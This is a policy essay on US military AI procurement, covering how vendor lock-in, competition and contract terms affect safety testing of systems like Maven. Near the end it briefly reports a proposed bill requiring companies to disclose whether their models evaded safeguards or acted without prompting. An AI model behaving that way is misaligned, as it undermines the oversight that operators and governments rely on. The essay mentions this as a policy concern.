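The best evidence on how competition affects defense contracts comes from much smaller purchases. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026) studies about 86,000 competitive Defense Department contracts from fiscal years 2015 to 2019, each worth between $10,000 and $40,000.

The study relies on a rule that agencies must advertise a contract on a central website if they expect it to exceed $25,000. Officials can advertise smaller contracts voluntarily and claim exemptions for larger ones, so the share of advertised contracts rises only from about 30 percent just below the threshold to 50 percent just above it. No other relevant rule changes at $25,000, so if the number of bids or delays also jumps there, advertising is the likely cause.

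Contracts just above the threshold drew about 0.4 more bids on average. The rule changed whether a contract was advertised in only about a fifth of cases, so the effect of advertising itself is several times larger. Advertising increased bids by roughly 60 percent, by the study's estimate.

Carril and colleagues needed a different method for prices, because a contract's price determines which side of the threshold it falls on. They compared the spread of prices among advertised and unadvertised contracts and estimated that advertising cut the price by 6 percent on average. But it also made cost overruns 7 percent more likely and delays 8 percent more likely.

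Advertising worsened performance mainly in the most complex quarter of product categories and had no clear effect in the rest. The study measured a category's complexity by how far its small contracts usually ran over budget. According to the study's model, advertising lowers the total cost of simple purchases but raises that of complex ones, where overruns outweigh the lower bids.

Overruns rose mainly because advertising contracts changed which companies won them, attracting companies that were more likely to run over budget. When Carril and colleagues compared each company only with itself, the increase in overruns fell by more than two-thirds and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, so facing more rivals mostly didn't make a given company's work worse.

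The same thing could happen with AI if a contract leaves out something important. Suppose an office wants a model that finds 95 percent of the vehicles in an agreed set of images. Suppose also that one in five capable companies would never check its model in snow or smoke, saving $1 million and allowing it to bid lower. If the office invites one company at random, it has a 20 percent chance of getting a careless one. If five companies bid and the lowest price wins, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one is careless and therefore that a careless company wins. The office could avoid this by also setting an error rate for snow and smoke, but only if it thinks of those conditions beforehand and can run the test.

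The study applies less well to how the Pentagon buys targeting software. The contracts it examined lasted 54 days on average and nearly always went to the lowest acceptable quote, while a large purchase can give weight to quality and past performance. The study also left out research and development and measured overruns and delays, not safety. It's good evidence that extra bidders can make a complex purchase worse when price decides the winner, but it doesn't show that a second supplier for Maven would make the platform less safe.

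### Would strict demands drive companies away?

If safety terms put companies off, a buyer that asks for more of these terms will have fewer suppliers to choose from. In his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023), who worked for the Defense Department, studied what puts companies off. He invited 370 companies to take a survey, which 111 completed, and interviewed people from 15.

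About three-quarters of the companies viewed the department favorably as a customer. Roughly as many agreed that competing for its contracts was slower and harder than competing for commercial ones. Many interviewees said their companies wouldn't bid on a contract that required the government's special cost accounting, and several said theirs would refuse one that gave the government unlimited or government purpose rights. None of them called the military's use of AI an absolute deal-breaker, though some start-ups wouldn't supply technology for lethal use.

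This extends easily to safety terms. Google could pay for a $2 million test without much trouble, but the bill might ruin a company with ten employees. One of Bowne's interviewees also pointed out that companies that get past the department's hurdles want to keep them in place. A demanding buyer could end up depending more on a few large suppliers.

However, the complaints in the thesis are about paperwork, delay and intellectual property, and the interviewees generally liked practical tests. One company new to defense competed only because the agency would judge demonstrations on a dataset that the agency supplied. The company beat a major defense contractor, and doubted that it would ever have won with a written proposal. So a test can attract companies that are better at building models than at writing proposals, especially if the government pays for the test.

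The companies in Bowne's sample volunteered, and about 84 percent were small businesses. He finished the thesis in February 2023, more than two years before the Pentagon's agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Those companies can afford lawyers and accountants, so the same demands would probably deter them less.

### A buyer that values speed

Another view is that safety standards depend mostly on what the buyer values, whom it employs and what tests exist, and that lock-in is secondary. Some of the best evidence for this is the January AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), in which Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment".

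Hegseth wrote that the department should encourage competition "to spur faster military AI integration" and decide which systems to fund or drop mainly by how much people use them and how they affect missions. His two primary criteria for buying models are quick delivery of new ones and performance on benchmarks of "objectivity", meant to exclude ideological "tuning". Those benchmarks might catch some factual errors, but neither criterion covers a targeting model's error rate.

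He also ordered program managers to make suppliers document their interfaces well enough for another company to connect its product without the original contractor's help. Defense One (2026) notes that people generally see open architecture as good for startups, and lists "responsible AI" among the "blockers" the strategy aims to remove. The department was therefore trying both to make suppliers easier to replace and to reduce safety review. The strategy does not connect easier replacement with stricter tests.

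Even a more cautious department would be short of staff and methods. With ten willing suppliers, the AI office would still have only three people on its responsible AI staff, and AI would still lack standard tests.

This view is weaker if it treats the department as one buyer with one set of priorities. NGA officials, an Army technology official and Congress have all pushed for stricter checks. When officials want a test, it still matters whether the supplier can refuse it.

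### Changing one thing at a time

A thought experiment can separate the effect of lock-in from the effect of the buyer's preferences. In a variation on the earlier bargaining example, the rival will include or omit the testing clause, as the customer prefers.

First, even if switching suppliers costs nothing, whether a system gets tested can depend on what the buyer wants. An office that values the clause at $30 million asks for it and gets it, because it can leave for free. An office that sees no value in the clause doesn't ask, so the system goes untested unless the supplier has its own reasons to test it. A third office, which expects two months of testing to cost it $20 million in lost time, prefers a supplier that promises to skip the test.

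The switching cost can also change while the buyer's wishes stay the same. The office that values the clause at $30 million can get it by threatening to switch if switching costs $20 million, but if switching costs $80 million, it has to pay for the clause or go without. The switching cost makes no difference to the office that sees no value in the clause.

The result reverses if the supplier is more cautious than the buyer. Suppose the supplier insists on a limit that the buyer would pay $40 million to remove, and the rival has no such limit. The buyer leaves if switching costs $20 million, but stays and accepts the limit if switching costs $80 million. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic looks like the first case, where switching costs the buyer less than accepting the limit.

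Low switching costs help buyers get what they want, whether or not they want safety. In practice, lock-in can be hard to distinguish from a lack of interest in safety, because an office that has expected a refusal for years may stop asking. A buyer's priorities can also change much faster than its switching costs, so dependence that does little harm under a secretary who values speed could be a serious problem for the next one. After a bad accident, or under a new secretary, the Pentagon might decide within weeks that it wants strict tests, while replacing Maven could take years.

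### The cases compared

The cases from the audits and the Anthropic dispute differ both in how much the buyer depended on the vendor and in what the buyer wanted. The table's dependence ratings are rough because nobody has published the switching costs.

| Case | Dependence at the time | Safety term or limit | Who wanted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA's Maven program | Low at first, then probably higher | Performance metrics | NGA officials | Vague early contracts, more specific later ones |
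| FEMA's disaster-planning tool | Low | Tests after the award | FEMA officials | Not possible under the existing contract |
| XM-30 targeting software | Low | None reported; the dispute was about price | Nobody, as far as is known | The Army refused the license |
| Project Linchpin | Low | Testing under a separate contract | The Army | Obtained |
| USAi | Low | Repeated tests of new models | General Services Administration | Obtained |
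| NGC2 prototype | Fairly low | Access controls, activity logs and software checks | An Army technology official | Fixed, according to the Army |
| Claude on classified networks: testing | High | Independent tests of each new model | The Pentagon and cloud providers | Obtained |
| Claude on classified networks: limits | High, but not high enough to prevent a switch | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic | In force for about two years, until the Pentagon changed suppliers |
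| OpenAI's classified deal | Low, though the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude | OpenAI's own technical safeguards | OpenAI | Obtained, according to OpenAI |
| Maven Smart System | High | "Rigorous testing and evaluation standards" | The deputy secretary | Not public |

Even these few cases are enough to disprove the claim that dependence on a vendor alone determines whether a system is independently tested. The tests of Claude show that independent testing is possible when dependence is high, and FEMA's planning tool shows that low dependence doesn't guarantee it.

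The table can't show how often any of this happens or how much difference lock-in makes. GAO chose its cases for variety, and others became public through a leaked memo or a lawsuit, so a supplier's quiet refusal could easily be missing. The cases also differ in many ways besides dependence.

Most of the cases involve low dependence, where the argument predicts little trouble. The Maven Smart System would be a much better test, but the public doesn't know what testing Palantir has agreed to.

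## Ways to keep a supplier replaceable

If a future defense secretary wants stricter tests of Maven than Palantir will accept, the outcome will depend on preparations that officials must start years earlier. A supplier is replaceable if the buyer has recently shown that it can move the work elsewhere within a known time, at a known cost and without an unacceptable rise in errors. A contractual right to leave gives much less assurance. Nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude, but moving its classified work to other models took about seven months.

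Suppose a contract entitles an office to all its data within 30 days. The office tests a switch with a rival supplier's engineers, who get 25 of its 40 workflows running in three months. The other 15 would stop if the office left its current supplier, even though the contract lets it leave at any time. The office now knows which workflows to fix and can start while its current system still works.

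### Five contract terms

| Term | What the supplier does | Main cost | Layer it frees | Safety or price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export in open formats | Hands over data, labels, logs and definitions in files that other software can read | Building the export and keeping it current | Mostly the platform | Mainly price |
| Paid transition help | Lends its staff to the buyer or the new supplier | Hourly fees | Both | Price, and fewer mistakes during the move |
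| Notice of model changes | Announces each new version a fixed time before release | Slower updates | Model, slightly | Safety |
| Return to an earlier version | Keeps the old version available for an agreed period | Running and securing two versions | Neither, but it buys time | Safety |
| Hidden test data | Lets the government test the model on examples the supplier never sees | Collecting and labeling new examples | Model | Both |

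Most of these terms appear in the White House's memorandum M-25-22, which doesn't bind buyers of targeting systems. Bright and colleagues recommend putting export formats, migration help and transition support into service agreements. They also cite a 2016 survey of 114 cloud customers, which found that contract terms worked best when customers also chose vendors that used standard formats. This makes sense, because a supplier can export data much more easily if it never stored the data in an unusual way.

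Notice of an update only helps if it leaves time to finish testing the new version, or if soldiers can stay on the old version until the results arrive. The right to stay can become worthless if the supplier stops fixing the old version's security flaws, or updates the platform so that the old version no longer works with it. The contract should therefore require security fixes and compatibility for the old version for a stated period, such as a year.

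Hidden test data makes it easier to switch suppliers because the government can give a rival the same test and compare the results. But the data is hard to keep hidden if the model runs on the supplier's servers, because the supplier receives every test image. It could train its next version on those images, and the next score would then be a poor measure of how the model handles unfamiliar vehicles. To prevent this, the government can run the test on its own network, but it needs a copy of the model. It can forbid the supplier to keep the images, but it must then trust the supplier to comply. Using new images each time requires neither, but is the most expensive option.

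### A clause that a supplier could obey and defeat

A contract officer might write the export term like this:

> Within 30 days after this contract ends, the Contractor shall deliver all Government data in an open, machine-readable format and provide up to 200 hours of transition assistance.

In the earlier example of an imaginary company of 14 tanks, the supplier could deliver all 14 maintenance records as a plain text table, which is open and machine-readable, but with column names like "f_0172". It might leave out the links between tanks and orders for parts, along with the 72-hour rule for counting a tank as available, because it regards links and rules as part of its software. It could also send the file on the thirtieth day, a month after users lost the system, and spend the 200 hours on meetings with staff who never worked on the project.

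A better clause would require the supplier to deliver a trial export every year of the contract, and would judge it by whether another system can use it to reproduce the platform's answers. The government would pick a team to load the export and run this test on a sample of units without the supplier's help. It would choose the sample after delivery so that the supplier couldn't prepare those records specially. For the tank company, the team would have to get the platform's answer of 12 available tanks out of 14, and the supplier would lose part of its fee if the export made that impossible.

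Suppliers would charge more for this clause because the other team's incompetence could lose them money. A rival on that team might also blame its own slow work on a poor export, so a laboratory with no interest in the contract would be a better judge.

### Interfaces and interchangeable models

Contract terms are easier to use if engineers have designed the system so that a vendor's model can be replaced. Bright and colleagues suggest putting an adapter between the government's software and each vendor's model. The adapter translates the model's inputs and outputs into a common form, so switching models requires only a new adapter. They also recommend containers, which package a program with what it needs to run on different companies' clouds, and ONNX, an open file format for AI models.

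Of these tools, containers mostly make it easier to change cloud providers. ONNX makes it easier to change the software that runs a model, but only when the government has the model's files, so it doesn't help with a chatbot that the government reaches through a company's servers. An adapter works whether or not the government has the files. Its main drawback, apart from the engineering time, is that a common form may leave out features that only one model has. An adapter can also help safety, because a laboratory can run the same test on several models without building a new setup for each.

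GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's most visible attempt to offer several models in one place. A user who dislikes Gemini's answer can ask ChatGPT or Grok. The choice of suppliers has also grown on classified networks. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) lists eight companies with new agreements for classified work, including Oracle and a start-up called Reflection.

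A chatbot is fairly easy to replace when a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. Replacing it is harder when software acts on the answers, because instructions tuned for one model may work badly with another. The department will have to retest those automated workflows each time it changes models, even if the adapter works perfectly.

### Why several models don't free the platform

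Suppose a command runs 40 workflows on a proprietary platform that offers three models. The command can replace a model by changing a setting in each workflow, repairing the instructions that no longer work and repeating the tests. But to replace the platform, it has to rebuild all 40 workflows and the data links, permissions, alerts and definitions they depend on. Adding a fourth model gives the command more choice of models but doesn't make the platform any easier to replace.

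The platform company can even gain from the arrangement. It may decide which models to connect and how quickly, and if the platform license ends, the command loses access to all the models at once. The command might get lower prices and better tests from competing model developers but still have no way to respond if the platform company refuses to show its threat rules to a laboratory.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that the state own the software in between. By "decision sovereignty" they mean a state's control over six things:

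- which AI outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- which version runs, and when it changes
- what the system refuses to do
- the logs
- the final approval of an action

In one proposed design, commercial models only produce analysis. A state-owned "orchestration layer" sends tasks to the models, converts their answers into a common format and picks a fallback if one model is unavailable. Other layers check the output against the state's rules, require a person's authorization and record what happened. Buyers would also ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

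Wei and Shu are right to focus on who controls routing. On Maven, Palantir's software connects the models to the work, so by their standard the Pentagon could contract with every AI developer in the country and still not control routing. They also point out that the right to return to an old version doesn't help much if someone else owns the system's central logic.

But the paper contains no experiment or cost estimate. Its design is the public outline of a method called the Energetic Paradigm. The authors keep the details as a trade secret, which is awkward in an argument against depending on proprietary systems. The government would have to staff the orchestration layer or hire a contractor to build it, and without adequate data rights it could become locked in to that contractor.

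State control also doesn't guarantee safer use. If the Pentagon had controlled what Claude refused to do, it could have removed Anthropic's limits without a dispute.

### Open-weight models

Using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, is probably the most useful of the architectural measures for safety testing. The government can keep its own copy and run it on its own machines, and nobody can withdraw that copy or change it without the government's knowledge. An outside laboratory can study it for as long as it likes, subject to the license, and old test results stay valid.

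Running an open-weight model itself also requires the most staff and hardware from the government, which has to run the model, secure it, tune it and decide when to replace it, all of which a supplier would otherwise do. The government also has fewer models to choose from. Basumallik and colleagues note that the fiscal 2026 defense act bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of DeepSeek, one of the best-known developers of open-weight models. A 2022 Pentagon memo cited by Bright and colleagues warns that open-source software can still lock in a buyer if only one company's specialists know how to run it. And an open-weight model inside Maven, like any other model there, keeps only the model layer replaceable.

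The Pentagon could keep another model as a fallback even if it preferred a commercial one for daily work. The fallback might make more mistakes, but officers would know roughly how many if someone had tested it beforehand.

### How much a yearly drill may cost

In a migration drill, the buyer briefly moves part of its work to another supplier's system. Once a year, a command could export its data, have a rival load it, and run ten workflows on both systems for a week. It would record how long the move took, how many workflows worked, and how many errors each system made on the hidden test data. The command would then have a measure of how hard it is to switch and some evidence about whether the replacement is safe.

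The earlier bargaining example shows when drills are worth the money. In it, a clause allowing independent tests is worth $30 million to the government, switching suppliers costs $80 million, and the government won't pay for a test it doesn't trust. If yearly drills cut the switching cost to $20 million and kept it there for a five-year contract, the government could credibly threaten to leave, both to get the clause and to punish a dishonest test.

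If the supplier gives up the clause for free, the drills gain the government $30 million, so they are worth running if they cost less than $6 million a year. But the supplier might charge close to $20 million for the clause, because leaving would cost the government that much. The drills would then gain the government only about $10 million, and would be worth running only if they cost less than about $2 million a year.

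Drills are also a form of insurance. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the government has to switch anyway, perhaps because the supplier fails or withdraws. The drills would cut the cost of that switch by $60 million, which is worth $3 million a year on average. In general, the most a yearly drill may cost is

*G* / *T* + *p* × *R*

where *G* is the bargaining gain over the contract, *T* is the contract's length in years, *p* is the yearly chance of a forced switch and *R* is the reduction in switching cost. Here that comes to 6 + 3, or $9 million a year at best, and $5 million if the supplier charges for the clause.

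A full test of the rival's system could use up that budget quickly. If the test brings the cost of the first drill to $15 million and the four later drills cost $4 million each, the average is $6.2 million per drill. The bargaining gain alone doesn't justify that cost, but the drills are worth it if the government also counts the insurance value and pays nothing for the clause.

Two changes to the example weaken the case for drills. If drills only brought the switching cost down to $40 million, leaving would still cost more than the clause is worth, so the bargaining gain would be zero, though the insurance would still be worth $2 million a year. If the government trusted the supplier and could buy the clause for $20 million, the tests would happen with or without drills. The drills could still save up to $20 million, or $4 million a year, but this bargaining gain would lower the price without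 improving safety.

The calculation also assumes that an equally good rival exists. Maven may not have one, in which case the department could only rehearse a return to older or simpler tools. That drill would still be useful because it would show, before a war, whether staff had already deleted the old systems.

### The two-source requirement

Defense Secretary Hegseth's acquisition memo of November 7, 2025 sets a "two-to-production" standard that looks like a direct remedy for lock-in. It requires programs to have at least two qualified sources for critical content unless officials waive the requirement, according to *From DAS to WAS* (2025), an analysis of the memo by the law firm Covington. The department had 180 days, until early May 2026, to issue guidance implementing the standard.

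The rule applies only "through initial production", and each service's acquisition executive can waive it, according to Hastings (2026) in *Discussion on Hegseth memo*, a briefing for the Aerospace Corporation. Her briefing has the title of a leaked draft, so the quoted wording may not be final. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Draft Memo Offers First Look at Pentagon Acquisition Reforms* describes the same end point in the draft, and the standard's name suggests that the final version kept it.

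Lawyers and engineers also disagree about whether the rule is meant for AI. Bright and colleagues treat it as mandatory for AI programs. *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*, by another law firm, Steptoe, presents two sources as the measure for hardware and open architecture as the measure for software. Steptoe's reading fits the wording better, because software has no production line. If the rule did cover AI and ended at something like initial production, it would lapse just as thousands of people started to depend on the product.

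Officials would also have to decide what needs two sources, because Hastings's version applies the rule at "the appropriate system decomposition level". An office could count ChatGPT and Gemini as two sources for the model inside Maven and never look for a second source for the platform itself.

A less noticed part of the memo may do more to keep suppliers replaceable. It has a rule on documented interfaces much like the one in the January AI strategy, but according to Hastings, it also has program leaders' scorecards count how many replacement parts other companies have successfully connected without the original developer's help. This measures whether a program is able to switch suppliers rather than whether it has the right to, although a leader could raise the count by replacing only the parts that are easiest to replace.

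The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, released with the memo, calls for open systems in all programs to avoid "vendor lock", but it also promises companies "bigger, longer deals" so that they will invest more. A long deal makes sense for a missile factory that takes years to build, but for a software platform it mainly delays when the supplier has to worry about losing the customer.

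### What Congress has enacted

The memo is department policy, which a later secretary can withdraw. Congress has enacted less that bears directly on replaceability. The fiscal 2026 defense act directs intelligence agencies to write model contract terms that reduce dependence on proprietary technology, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Those terms could help the NGA's Maven program. The act also creates a task force to promote AI "sandboxes", isolated environments where staff can test models without affecting live systems. Basumallik and colleagues discuss using sandboxes for training and experiments, but a sandbox would also be a good place for a migration drill.

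The fiscal 2027 defense bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on July 22, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate version (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In November, a summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the authorization act by its Senate bill number.

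The House and Senate versions of the FY2027 NDAA would both make government purpose rights the default under their right-to-repair provisions, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). The Senate version is narrower and doesn't address how those rights would reach commercial suppliers and subcontractors, so its effect on AI bought as a commercial product is hard to predict.

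The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a subcommittee draft from May that would set up a program to report and track AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The draft would also create a framework for quickly approving and deploying models on the department's AI platforms. Faster approval would make models easier to replace, but it would help safety only if the department still tested them.

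The transparency bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October 2026, which has not become law, would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions. Vincent reports that these companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours and material vulnerabilities within seven days. Officials could use these reports to decide when to leave a supplier, but the reports wouldn't make leaving cheaper.

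The Pentagon's contract guidance of October 20 gives buyers templates for enforcing President Trump's order that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes standard wording for solicitations and contracts. Offices can adapt the wording, but the underlying rules are mandatory. The article doesn't mention exporting data, returning to an old version or changing suppliers. Still, the guidance shows that the department can write standard AI clauses and send them to all its buyers when its leaders care about the subject, and it could distribute an exit clause the same way.

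### Allied governments

Allies face the same choice, with the added worry that their supplier is foreign. Britain's Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a contract worth about £240 million in December 2025 without a competition. The same month, the Swiss magazine *Republik* reported that an internal Swiss army assessment had advised the army to consider alternatives to Palantir, partly because the US government might gain access to the army's data. The decision was easier for the Swiss because they weren't already using the software.

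Wei and Shu suggest that allies don't need identical models to work together, as long as their systems share interfaces, logs and rules for human authorization. A country could then choose its own supplier without cutting itself off from its allies, but someone would still have to build the alternative. France's domestic intelligence service has used Palantir since 2016. French officials have spoken for years of replacing it with a French product, but in December 2025 the service renewed the contract for another three years.
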